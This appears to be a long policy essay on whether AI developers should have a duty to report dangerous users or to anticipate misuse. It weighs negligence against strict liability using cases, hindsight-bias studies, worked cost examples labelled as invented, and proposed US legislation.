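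Predicting violence is very hard even for trained psychotherapists, as Lior notes, and the employees who review flagged conversations may have no such training. Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist's duty extends to dangers they should have recognised by the standards of their profession, but content reviewers have no comparable profession to set those standards. This is a good reason to limit any duty to dangers that reviewers actually recognised. Such a limit would not help OpenAI if its reviewers concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible risk, as British Columbia alleges.

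The duty may be easier to impose on developers than on therapists, who break a professional promise when they report a patient. Lior argues that the weaker norms of privacy online lower the threshold for disclosure. OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, so no promise prevented it from calling the police. But people can still have much to lose where their legal protection is weak. Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch millions of users who discuss their health, marriages and legal troubles, and that governments might misuse the data collected. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to a chatbot or anyone else, which is much the same objection that therapists made to *Tarasoff*.

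Poddar's clinicians could also tell whom he meant to kill. A user who fantasises about shooting pupils may not mention a school, and *Thompson* suggests that a developer would then have nobody to warn. But the police do not need the victim's name to visit the user. According to British Columbia, OpenAI had a name, an email address and a rough location for both of Van Rootselaar's accounts. Requiring an identifiable victim makes good sense for a duty to warn victims, but much less for a duty to call the police.

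Lior favours a narrow duty that covers only conversations automated systems have already flagged, and considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because employees had read the flagged conversations. *Gavalas v. Google* is less straightforward. A father filed the case in March 2026 after his son's suicide, alleging that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior thinks so many flags may be enough to support a claim. But if nobody read them, they are evidence only of what Google could have known, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may have an enormous number of flags.

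### How many innocent people a reporting rule would name

Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and that 100 of them will plan a serious attack this year. These numbers, like the rest in this example, are invented. An automatic system flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, among them novelists, players of shooting games and people who hate their boss. That makes about 50,000 innocent people. Employees read every flagged conversation and refer some of the users to the police. How many they refer depends on the threshold:

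| Employees refer a user if the threat is | Attackers referred | Innocent users referred | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Credible | 81 | 2,500 | 3% |
| Impossible to rule out | 89 | 15,000 | 0.6% |

Dropping the imminence requirement finds 36 more attackers but also sends the police to 2,400 more innocent people, about 67 for each extra attacker. Lowering the threshold again finds only eight more attackers and sends the police to more than 1,500 additional innocent people for each one. No threshold would find the ten attackers whom the system never flagged.

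Under the middle rule, 97% of referrals are mistaken, but that does not make it a bad rule. Each person referred has about a 3% chance of planning an attack, compared with one in five million for the average user, and many police forces would want to know about them. Most of the innocent people would have an uncomfortable half hour. Some would suffer much more, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis, and a dissident who writes angrily about an authoritarian government has good reason to fear its police.

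The example's results depend heavily on the number of real attackers, which nobody knows. If there were 10 instead of 100, a developer using the middle rule would still refer 2,500 innocent people but would find only about eight attackers.

OpenAI's policy in June 2025 resembled the top row. Its later promise to report credible threats seems closer to the middle row, provided the company no longer requires a threat to be imminent. Under that requirement, OpenAI could have followed its policy exactly and still not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge case, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The base-rate problem is also a much weaker excuse for not reporting when trained employees have read the conversations and recommended a report. It counts mainly against a rule of sending every flag, or every doubtful one, to the police.

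### Laws that require a referral

American law requires online services to report one kind of crime. A service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police, but the service does not have to search for it. Recognising an unlawful image is usually much easier than predicting a shooting, so false alarms are a smaller problem.

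The main federal statute governing whether services can report threats of violence is the Stored Communications Act. It generally bars them from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but it allows, and does not require, them to alert the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The Act may not cover chatbots. OpenAI relied on it to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

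California's SB 53 would not have required a report either. Its 24-hour reporting deadline applies only where the danger to life comes from a critical safety incident, and a user's plan to commit a shooting with an ordinary gun is not one.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is broader. It requires a hosting company to promptly inform the police or the courts when it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime threatening a person's life or safety. This applies even if the threat is not imminent and the victim is not identifiable. Hosting companies are those that store information for their users, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's developer is one of them.

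Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced in September that she had asked Canadian federal officials to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. That change would punish a company for its part in a crime. A reporting law would be narrower because it could simply require a company to report a user, even if the company had done nothing to help that user.

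## The arguments for and against each duty

A law that makes a company report a dangerous user concerns a danger the company already knows about. Making a developer look for misuse that nobody has reported is more controversial. Some arguments about this depend on facts that researchers could measure, such as how many people a new kind of fraud harms before it is reported and stopped. Others depend on views about fairness, such as whether a company should ever be held responsible for a customer's crime.

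### The case for anticipating misuse

The case has four premises:

1. A duty to respond requires nothing of a developer until someone reports a misuse.
2. People usually report a misuse only after it has hurt someone.
3. Some of that harm is permanent.
4. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does, and can often prevent the harm most cheaply.

If all four claims are true, a developer that waits for reports will let people suffer permanent harm that it could reasonably have prevented.

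A duty to respond begins, by definition, when the developer receives a report. The claim that reports come too late for the first victim is empirical, and it has exceptions. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and Anthropic could repair the weakness without waiting for a criminal to use it. But nobody is likely to warn a developer that one pupil is about to make a sexual picture of another. In *Isaacs*, a case about a car park, the California Supreme Court similarly objected to a rule under which the first victim always loses.

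A defender of notice rules might reply that there will be few first victims. Ball (2025) gives a reason to doubt this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, although he opposes lawsuits against developers over their users' misuse. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day, each of which the police must pursue separately. He considers it unjust to leave that whole burden to the police and the taxpayer.

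Some misuse causes permanent harm. A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can recall an intimate picture that a whole school has copied, or revive the dead. Permanence makes prevention more valuable, because damages are a poor substitute for it. But permanence cannot create a duty by itself, since the law tolerates many activities that cause permanent harm, including driving. The developer still has to weigh the value of prevention against the burden of prevention.

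The claim about cost concerns fairness as well as fact. A reader commenting on *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that when a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss. Leaving it with the bystander is also a policy choice, and only the developer could have spent money to make the product safer. Weil (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that an unhappy user can put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor, but an injured stranger can't.

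However, the developer is not always the one who can prevent harm most easily. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer for a day may stop more fraud than a chatbot that refuses to write the message, because the fraudster can write it himself. A novice trying to make a virus has fewer alternatives to the model, so a refusal may prevent more harm in that case. The premise has to be tested separately for each class of misuse.

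### When acting early is worth the cost

A simple model, adapted from the Hand formula, combines these considerations. Acting early on a class of misuse is worth the extra cost when

c < p × r × n × h

where:

- c is the extra cost of acting before a report instead of after one
- p is the chance that the misuse appears at all
- r is the share of the harm that the early safeguard would prevent
- n is the number of incidents before a report would bring a fix
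- h is the average harm per incident

In one invented case, criminals might use a chatbot to pose as solicitors and divert house buyers' deposits. In another, someone might use a model to help make a virus.

| | Stolen deposits | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it appears (p) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share prevented (r) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Incidents before a fix (n) | 20 | 1 |
| Harm per incident (h) | $50,000 | $200 billion |
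| Expected harm prevented | $80,000 | $1 billion |
| Extra cost (c) | $2 million | $200 million |
| Act early? | No | Yes |

The developer should wait for reports about stolen deposits but act early against the virus, even though the virus is ten times less likely.

The first result depends heavily on how quickly reports arrive. If 500 buyers lost their deposits before a fix, the expected harm prevented would equal the $2 million cost. With Ball's 10,000 frauds in a day, an average loss of $2,500 would match that cost. Developers could estimate n from their records of complaints and closed accounts, but they rarely publish such figures. For an open-weight model, n has no obvious limit, because a fix can't reach the copies that criminals already have.

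The result for the virus depends on a probability nobody can measure. Spending $200 million to act early is worthwhile if the chance exceeds one in 500. An expert who estimates one in 100 and another who estimates one in 1,000 would therefore reach opposite conclusions, and no record of past attacks can show which is right.

The model also treats each class of misuse separately, although a check on new accounts might hinder both fraudsters and stalkers, which would make it worth more than a calculation for either alone would show. It omits what a developer may learn by waiting, even though a safeguard designed after the first few reports may work better than one designed by guesswork. The cost c must include lawful work that the safeguard blocks, and r must exclude crimes that people would commit with another company's AI instead.

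Finally, the model gives a dollar the same weight whoever loses it. A young couple who lose a $50,000 deposit may lose all their savings, while a large developer would barely notice spending the same sum on testing. It is even harder to put a price on the humiliation of a pupil whose classmates have shared a fake picture of her.

### The case for responding to reports

People who favour a duty to respond make five main claims:

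1. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee how people will misuse it.
2. Once harm has happened, juries will think it was foreseeable whether or not it was.
3. Developers that fear liability will block lawful uses.
4. The person who commits a crime should answer for it, not the company that made the tool.
5. Small developers cannot afford to anticipate misuse.

Unlike the premises for anticipation, which work only together, each of these is a reason by itself. Refuting one leaves the others standing.

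### A spring that makes people intelligent

Ball illustrates the point about foreseeability with a thought experiment in which human beings still have the minds of apes. Someone finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, fences it off, and sells the water. Ball asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone ever does with intelligence. A railway can cause only a limited range of accidents, but people use intelligence for everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that a seller of intelligence could not foresee.

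Ramakrishnan worries that the misuses of a general-purpose model are too varied to foresee. Ball has the opposite worry, that a court could call all of them foreseeable. Both would therefore limit liability.

Negligence law, though, would make the seller pay only if the seller had omitted a reasonable precaution. If a cheap filter removed the drinkers' ability to make nerve gas and left the rest of their intelligence intact, selling unfiltered water would look careless. Developers have filters, though imperfect ones, and the premise is in any case weak for the kinds of misuse they already know about.

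### Hindsight and the Duluth drawbridge

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how it affects judgments of negligence.

In one experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates watched a half-hour slide show about a drawbridge in Duluth. One group saw a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator for the winter, when no ships used the river, to raise the bridge if a flood threatened. The other group saw a trial with the same evidence, except that the city had decided against an operator, debris had caught under the bridge, and a flood had damaged a bakery. This group decided whether a flood had been likely enough that the city should have hired an operator. Both groups applied a threshold based on the Hand formula.

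*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, from Temple Law School, describes a study by Kamin and Rachlinski in which 24% of the students who did not know about a flood wanted the city to hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who did know said it should have hired one. The students who knew also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. A judge warned some of them about hindsight and told them to consider how else events might have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

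The Jury Expert describes a similar experiment by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railway that the authorities had ordered to stop running. Of the participants who had to decide in advance, 33% thought it should stay closed. Of those who learned that a train had crashed and spilled toxic material, 67% called the company negligent for running trains on it. Judges are also prone to hindsight bias, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

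The evidence for hindsight bias is therefore good, but these experiments do not show how large the bias would be in a lawsuit over AI. Kamin and Rachlinski's students did not discuss the case as a jury would, and their case concerned a flood, so there was no criminal to share the blame, as there could be when someone misuses a model. Instructing jurors about the bias may also help, and *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from one such instruction.

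*Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was or of the quality of the decision that led to it. Suppose one expert gave an attack a 50% chance and another gave it 1%, and a jury had no reason to prefer either. If the attack happens, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the first expert's estimate. But the jury would be wrong to conclude that anyone could have seen the attack coming. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a related mistake, outcome bias, which is assuming that someone who caused an accident must have been careless.

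Hindsight also affects notice rules that depend on what a company should have realised. A jury that knows about a school shooting will probably find the shooter's earlier conversations with a chatbot more alarming than the employee who read them did. Among notice rules, only a strict one, such as a rule that requires a formal notice about a particular account, largely avoids this problem. A regulator can also avoid it by judging a developer's safety tests before anyone knows what users will do. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument against letting juries decide, after the harm, what was foreseeable than against requiring developers to anticipate harm.

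### What honest users would lose

The example of the model that teaches programming suggests that a developer that must pay for harmful answers has a reason to refuse harmless requests too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* warns that negligence law may be unpredictable enough to make many companies restrict their models too much. For example, a company worried about defamation might stop its model from discussing named people at all, which would also deprive users of accurate information. The article still doubts that companies should have complete immunity, because many people will act on an AI's answer without checking it.

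Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a precedent. Liability has probably driven some useful ones off the market, and when Congress protected manufacturers from it, research flourished and several new vaccines appeared.

Economists have suggested that the government subsidise useful AI for its benefits while developers pay for all the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles each request. If a user asks for code that has both honest and criminal uses, even a well-subsidised developer saves money by refusing. The subsidy would have to reward answering that kind of request, and few officials could design such a subsidy.

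Developers can measure how much lawful use a safeguard blocks, and that amount can fall, as Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2 suggest. Notice rules also block lawful material, as copyright takedowns show. But a wrongful takedown usually affects one item or account, while a model trained to refuse a subject refuses everyone who asks about it. A regulator could limit wrongful refusals by requiring developers to measure them as well as dangerous answers.

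### Whether the criminal alone should answer

Ball compares AI with the telephone and electricity. If someone defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a customer had misused its electricity. Society relies on such technologies for so many purposes that holding their suppliers liable for every misuse would make them liable for wrongdoing throughout society.

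A chatbot can contribute more to a fraud than electricity or a phone line can, which weakens the comparison between AI developers and utilities. A phone company carries the fraudster's words, but a chatbot can write them, adapt them to each victim and answer the victim's questions. The developer can also train the chatbot not to do this. A court can hold the developer responsible without excusing the criminal.

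Ball acknowledges that the government regulates many of these industries heavily. So he is arguing against lawsuits over misuse, not against every duty to anticipate it. He would protect developers from such suits only if they met external safety standards.

Ball also has practical objections to lawsuits. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. Victims would tend to sue the richest company rather than the most blameworthy. Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic, and Ball expects that anyone it harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest company to sue. He also argues that lawsuits are an expensive way to help victims, citing estimates that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches them, compared with 85% under the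 federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

Ball also argues that any liability for misuse would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer could always have controlled its model better by keeping it closed. This goes too far, because a jury can weigh what openness contributes to research and competition, and might find it reasonable to have released the weights.

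### What small developers can afford

Every claim costs money to defend, even if the company wins. A large company can hire good lawyers and pay an occasional judgment from its own funds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* warns that new competitors may be unable to do either, and that insurers may refuse to cover them.

Historical evidence supports this concern. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, doctors, nurseries and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find affordable insurance because liability had become so uncertain. It is unclear whether AI companies would face the same difficulty, because legislators have reformed tort law considerably since then.

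The same Volokh Conspiracy post replies that other industries have faced these costs for decades, on the theory that innovation should not come at the expense of the people it injures. A victim is no better off when the product comes from a small company. Lawmakers can also vary the duty, as California did by reserving its heavier requirements for large companies. A revenue threshold makes less sense for a small company with a very dangerous model, so the duty should depend on the model's abilities as well as the company's size.

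### Weil's case for strict liability

Under strict liability, courts would not need to ask what a developer should have foreseen. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting rock and keeping a tiger, which both carry strict liability because courts consider them "abnormally dangerous".

Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model. Under strict liability, the company would have to consider both questions.

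Weil sees two other advantages in making companies pay according to the harm that actually occurs. Society would not need to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, and companies would have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. He thinks fears that this would slow innovation are exaggerated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to build it even if they have to pay for the damage.

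Ramakrishnan disputes the claim that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is careless if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone*, the English cricket case, Lord Reid said that if a ground could not be used without substantial risk, nobody should play there.

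A victim who shows that a developer skipped a test must normally also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because the technology is so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's crew noticed that a sailor was missing more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain did not turn back to search. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay in full.

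It is doubtful whether existing law would treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. An activity in common use cannot qualify under the Third Restatement, and courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous things. Weil answers that training frontier models is clearly not in common use, because it takes so much computing power. He thinks the main dispute will be whether a highly significant risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects the argument about common use to weaken as more companies build such models.

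Even the bill Weil helped design, Rhode Island's SB 358, would not impose strict liability for deliberate misuse. Under the bill, a developer could be liable when its system did something that would be a tort if a person did it, but only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the act or could reasonably have foreseen it. It would cover a system that stole people's identities after a user innocently told it to start a profitable business, but not a chatbot that a gang used to pose as stranded grandchildren.

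### Reasons not to investigate

A developer that is liable only for misuse it knows about has an incentive not to look for it. A company that never examines how people use its chatbot will seldom discover a fraud, and failing to look is not by itself wilful blindness. A duty to anticipate misuse should correct this incentive, because a company could then be at fault for running no tests.

Ramakrishnan argues that the correction is incomplete, because tests that show a developer's care can also give a victim evidence against the developer. Strict liability would not solve this. The victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of what the developer knew could still lead to punitive damages, which a court awards as punishment on top of compensation. Any test that links the model to a harm also makes the developer more likely to have to pay damages.

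The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If hackers use a closed model, the developer's logs may prove it, but if they use an open-weight model, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. Strict liability would therefore give a developer some reason to choose the release that is harder to trace, even if it is more dangerous. Negligence law discourages that choice, because a jury could find it careless.

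The evidence for this argument mainly concerns manufacturers of toxic substances and other dangerous products, not AI companies. Some AI developers publish detailed tests that make their models look dangerous, so liability does not stop all investigation. But outsiders cannot count the tests that companies decided not to run. A regulator could weaken the incentive to remain ignorant by requiring developers to run certain tests, whatever the results might be.

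### When the harm is more than the company is worth

Liability also deters less when a company could not pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cost $5 trillion with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the less harmful release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by taking more care, so it has a reason to take it.

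He also supplies the figures used earlier to illustrate the Hand formula. In his example, a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, society would benefit from the comprehensive safeguards, and the developer is worth only $5 billion. The table gives the developer's total expected cost under three rules, counting the safeguards and the most it could pay in damages. Under negligence, a developer that meets the required standard pays no damages.

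| Safeguards | Remaining risk | Strict liability | Negligence, if advanced safeguards are enough | Negligence, if only comprehensive safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

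Under strict liability, the developer saves the most money by adopting only the basic safeguards. Under negligence, it will adopt the advanced ones if the court accepts them as sufficient. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive safeguards, but by his own figures they cost far more than it could save. If the court requires them, the developer will return to the basic safeguards and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

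Managers may respond even less than this calculation suggests. Hyperdimensional argues that they tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks instead of spending money on them. A company that has already caused a disaster may also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan explains that a company expecting a court judgment to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it might rush out another dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

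Weil's answer is to make companies pay more for smaller disasters. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, would make punitive damages easier to obtain, and AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes his proposal to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". A company could then face large but payable damages for an incident that might easily have been much worse. This works only if a smaller disaster comes before a catastrophe, but a developer's first disaster could be its largest. Ramakrishnan therefore wants officials or independent experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing these risks.

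## Proposals to combine, limit or replace the two duties

Other American proposals go beyond outside checks and would change when developers are liable. Some would protect them from lawsuits over misuse, and others would make them liable for defective models even if they had been careful.

The proposals would treat the following case differently. Suppose a fraud ring uses a closed chatbot to write emails that impersonate a supplier and tell small firms that its bank details have changed. The developer never tested the chatbot for this kind of fraud. A bank reports the ring's chatbot account to the developer on 3 June and the police report it again on 17 June, but the developer acts on neither report, and the account stays open until August. Ten firms pay the ring before the first report and 25 after it, and each loses $30,000.

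A duty only to respond would protect most of the 25 later firms, but not all, because the developer would have a reasonable time to act. A duty to anticipate could protect all 35, if reasonable testing and safeguards would have stopped the ring. Ordinary negligence law may not compensate any of the firms, because they lost only money.

### Stopping states from penalising developers for users' crimes

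The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on 20 March 2026, recommends to Congress that states should not be able to penalise AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It also recommends that states should not regulate AI development at all, because such development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children.

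The administration proposes little to replace the state rules it would remove. It wants Congress to require AI services likely to be used by children to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Its only recommendation on fraud is more law enforcement. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* notes that child safety is the only area where developers would have new obligations.

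It is unclear whether the 25 later firms could still sue under state law. Read narrowly, "penalize" covers only fines and other punishments, so private claims for damages would not be affected. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) think the wording could lead to a significant liability shield. If it did, the firms would argue that they were suing over the developer's own failure to act on two reports. The developer would reply that the firms would have no claim without the ring's crime.

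Tran expects many disputes of this kind, because nobody has settled where a duty about design ends and liability for users' conduct begins. Her example of a clear design duty is California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. An operator without one has broken the law whatever its users do. She thinks developers could more easily challenge broader duties as disguised penalties for what users did. Such duties include continuous monitoring and adapting safeguards as patterns of use change. Developers could make the same argument against a state law that required them to strengthen their safeguards after reports of fraud. The White House clause could therefore be a greater threat to a duty to respond than to a narrow duty to anticipate, such as a requirement to run a particular test before release.

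The best argument for the clause is that a developer can hardly build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest state could set the rule for the whole country. That supports having a single national standard, but it doesn't justify having none. Just Security mainly objects that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, and the clause would override that principle for AI alone. It adds that keeping general laws may not help much, because companies tell legislators that these laws are sufficient, then argue in court that they do not apply to chatbots.

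### What the gun makers' statute still allows

Cooper and colleagues compare the possible shield with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the 2005 statute that blocked Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. Its protection has several exceptions:

- **Negligent entrustment:** a seller can be liable for supplying a gun to someone it knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously, if that person then does so.
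- **Knowing violations:** a manufacturer or seller can be liable if it knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and this caused the harm.
- **Defects:** a manufacturer or seller can be liable for a defect that causes injury when someone uses the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This exception does not apply if the person fired it deliberately and committed a crime by doing so.

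An AI version of negligent entrustment would keep much of the duty to respond. After 3 June the developer should have known what the ring was doing but kept supplying the chatbot. Congress would have to extend the rule to financial loss, because the gun statute defines negligent entrustment in terms of physical injury.

An AI version of the exception for knowing violations would preserve any specific duties legislators had written. It could also let states impose such duties, since the gun statute's exception covers violations of state as well as federal law. The exception for defects would do very little to support a duty to anticipate crime, because the user's crime would defeat the claim. A developer could leave out a cheap safeguard against fraud without being liable to the victims for the design.

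The White House framework includes none of these exceptions, though it preserves general state laws. Congress could protect developers from suits over crimes they knew nothing about while keeping an exception for developers that ignore a specific warning.

### A safe harbour in return for inspection

Ball would protect developers from misuse suits on these terms:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
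2. A developer can choose to seek certification from one of them. That body sets safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year.
3. While the developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The private body can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards. The protection also does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

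Developers would remain liable under statutes such as consumer protection laws, and for harm a model causes while the company itself is using it.

The plan would keep a duty to anticipate misuse, but an auditor would apply it before the harm rather than a jury afterwards. Ball wants the private bodies to reduce fraud, among other harms, so an auditor could have required the developer to test for emails about changed bank details. If the auditor had overlooked this, the ten firms that paid before 3 June would have had no tort claim.

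The 25 later firms could argue that the developer was grossly negligent in ignoring two reports about a named account. A firm that paid in late July would have a much stronger case than one that paid on 4 June. The exception therefore works as a limited duty to respond, which a developer breaches only by behaving very badly. Even if the firms proved gross negligence, they would face the ordinary limits on recovering purely financial losses.

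The most serious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient private body. Ball answers that the commission could withdraw a careless body's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. He admits this is a blunt instrument. It would also be hard to use, because there are few frontier developers and one body might certify most of them. Punishing that body would then expose several blameless companies to lawsuits. Another difficulty is that the private bodies would need to recruit experts from the companies they inspect. Ball suggests making employees sell their shares in those companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry.

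He also describes a version that protects developers only when the harm is below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the law could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or offer no protection. Developers would still face the threat of lawsuits over the largest disasters.

### Blackburn's duty to users

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft of nearly 300 pages on 18 March, two days before the White House framework. *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes the draft's central duty, which would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" of their products to prevent or reduce any "reasonably foreseeable" harm.

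That wording combines the two duties. Releasing a chatbot without testing it for a familiar kind of fraud could be careless design, and leaving two reports unanswered could be careless operation. But the duty would not help the firms, because the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent harm "to users", and the only user here is the ring.

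ITIF objects that the language is too vague and broad and would expose developers to a great deal of legal risk. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) also calls the duty vague, but notes that the Federal Trade Commission would write rules on minimum safeguards. These would give developers a clearer idea of where to start, though not necessarily of when they had done enough.

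### Two drafts about catastrophe

In June the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that concentrates on much larger harms. *The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" and uses SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents.

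The draft also addresses a weakness of SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, licensed outside auditors would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

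The ring took $1.05 million in all, about a thousandth of the property threshold, so the developer would have no duty to look for this fraud and no new duty to act on the reports. The draft would double the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to $2 million and increase the penalties when the criminal uses AI. Higher penalties might deter the ring if its members expected the police to catch them. The firms would keep any existing claims, because the draft preserves common-law remedies and state laws on how people use AI.

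The main objection is that, in exchange for these rules, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that critics consider development the stage that matters most for safety. The audits and transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

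Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a successor on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" but applies it to the risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. This wording suits misuse, in which a person and a model both contribute to the harm. Under the Act, only "very large" developers would have their frameworks assessed for adequacy. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines these as companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not face that assessment.

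Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty that might have been stricter. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government might be able to block a model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test its products.

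This resembles the reasonable-care rule in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. However, on 14 September, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a text, so there is no wording on foreseeable harm to compare with the other drafts. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable" either. Without that definition, no one can tell how much the duty would require developers to anticipate, though it would plainly not cover the ring.

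### Liability for defective models

Title VII of Blackburn's draft would help the firms more than her duty of care would. It would let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective AI systems. Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* that victims could claim for financial and reputational harm as well as injury and property damage. That would remove the biggest obstacle for all 35 firms, including the ten that paid before anyone reported the ring.

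Title VII closely resembles the AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. *S. 2937* (US Senate, 2025) would make a developer liable for careless design and warnings. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", even if it took all possible care. This is the most direct federal wording on misuse. A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that a criminal had used the product for an unintended purpose.

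The firms would still have to prove a defect, and a chatbot that writes convincing business emails is doing what its customers want. If they sued over careless design, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A safeguard that recognised messages about changed bank details might count as such a design, unless it also blocked messages from many honest suppliers who had changed banks.

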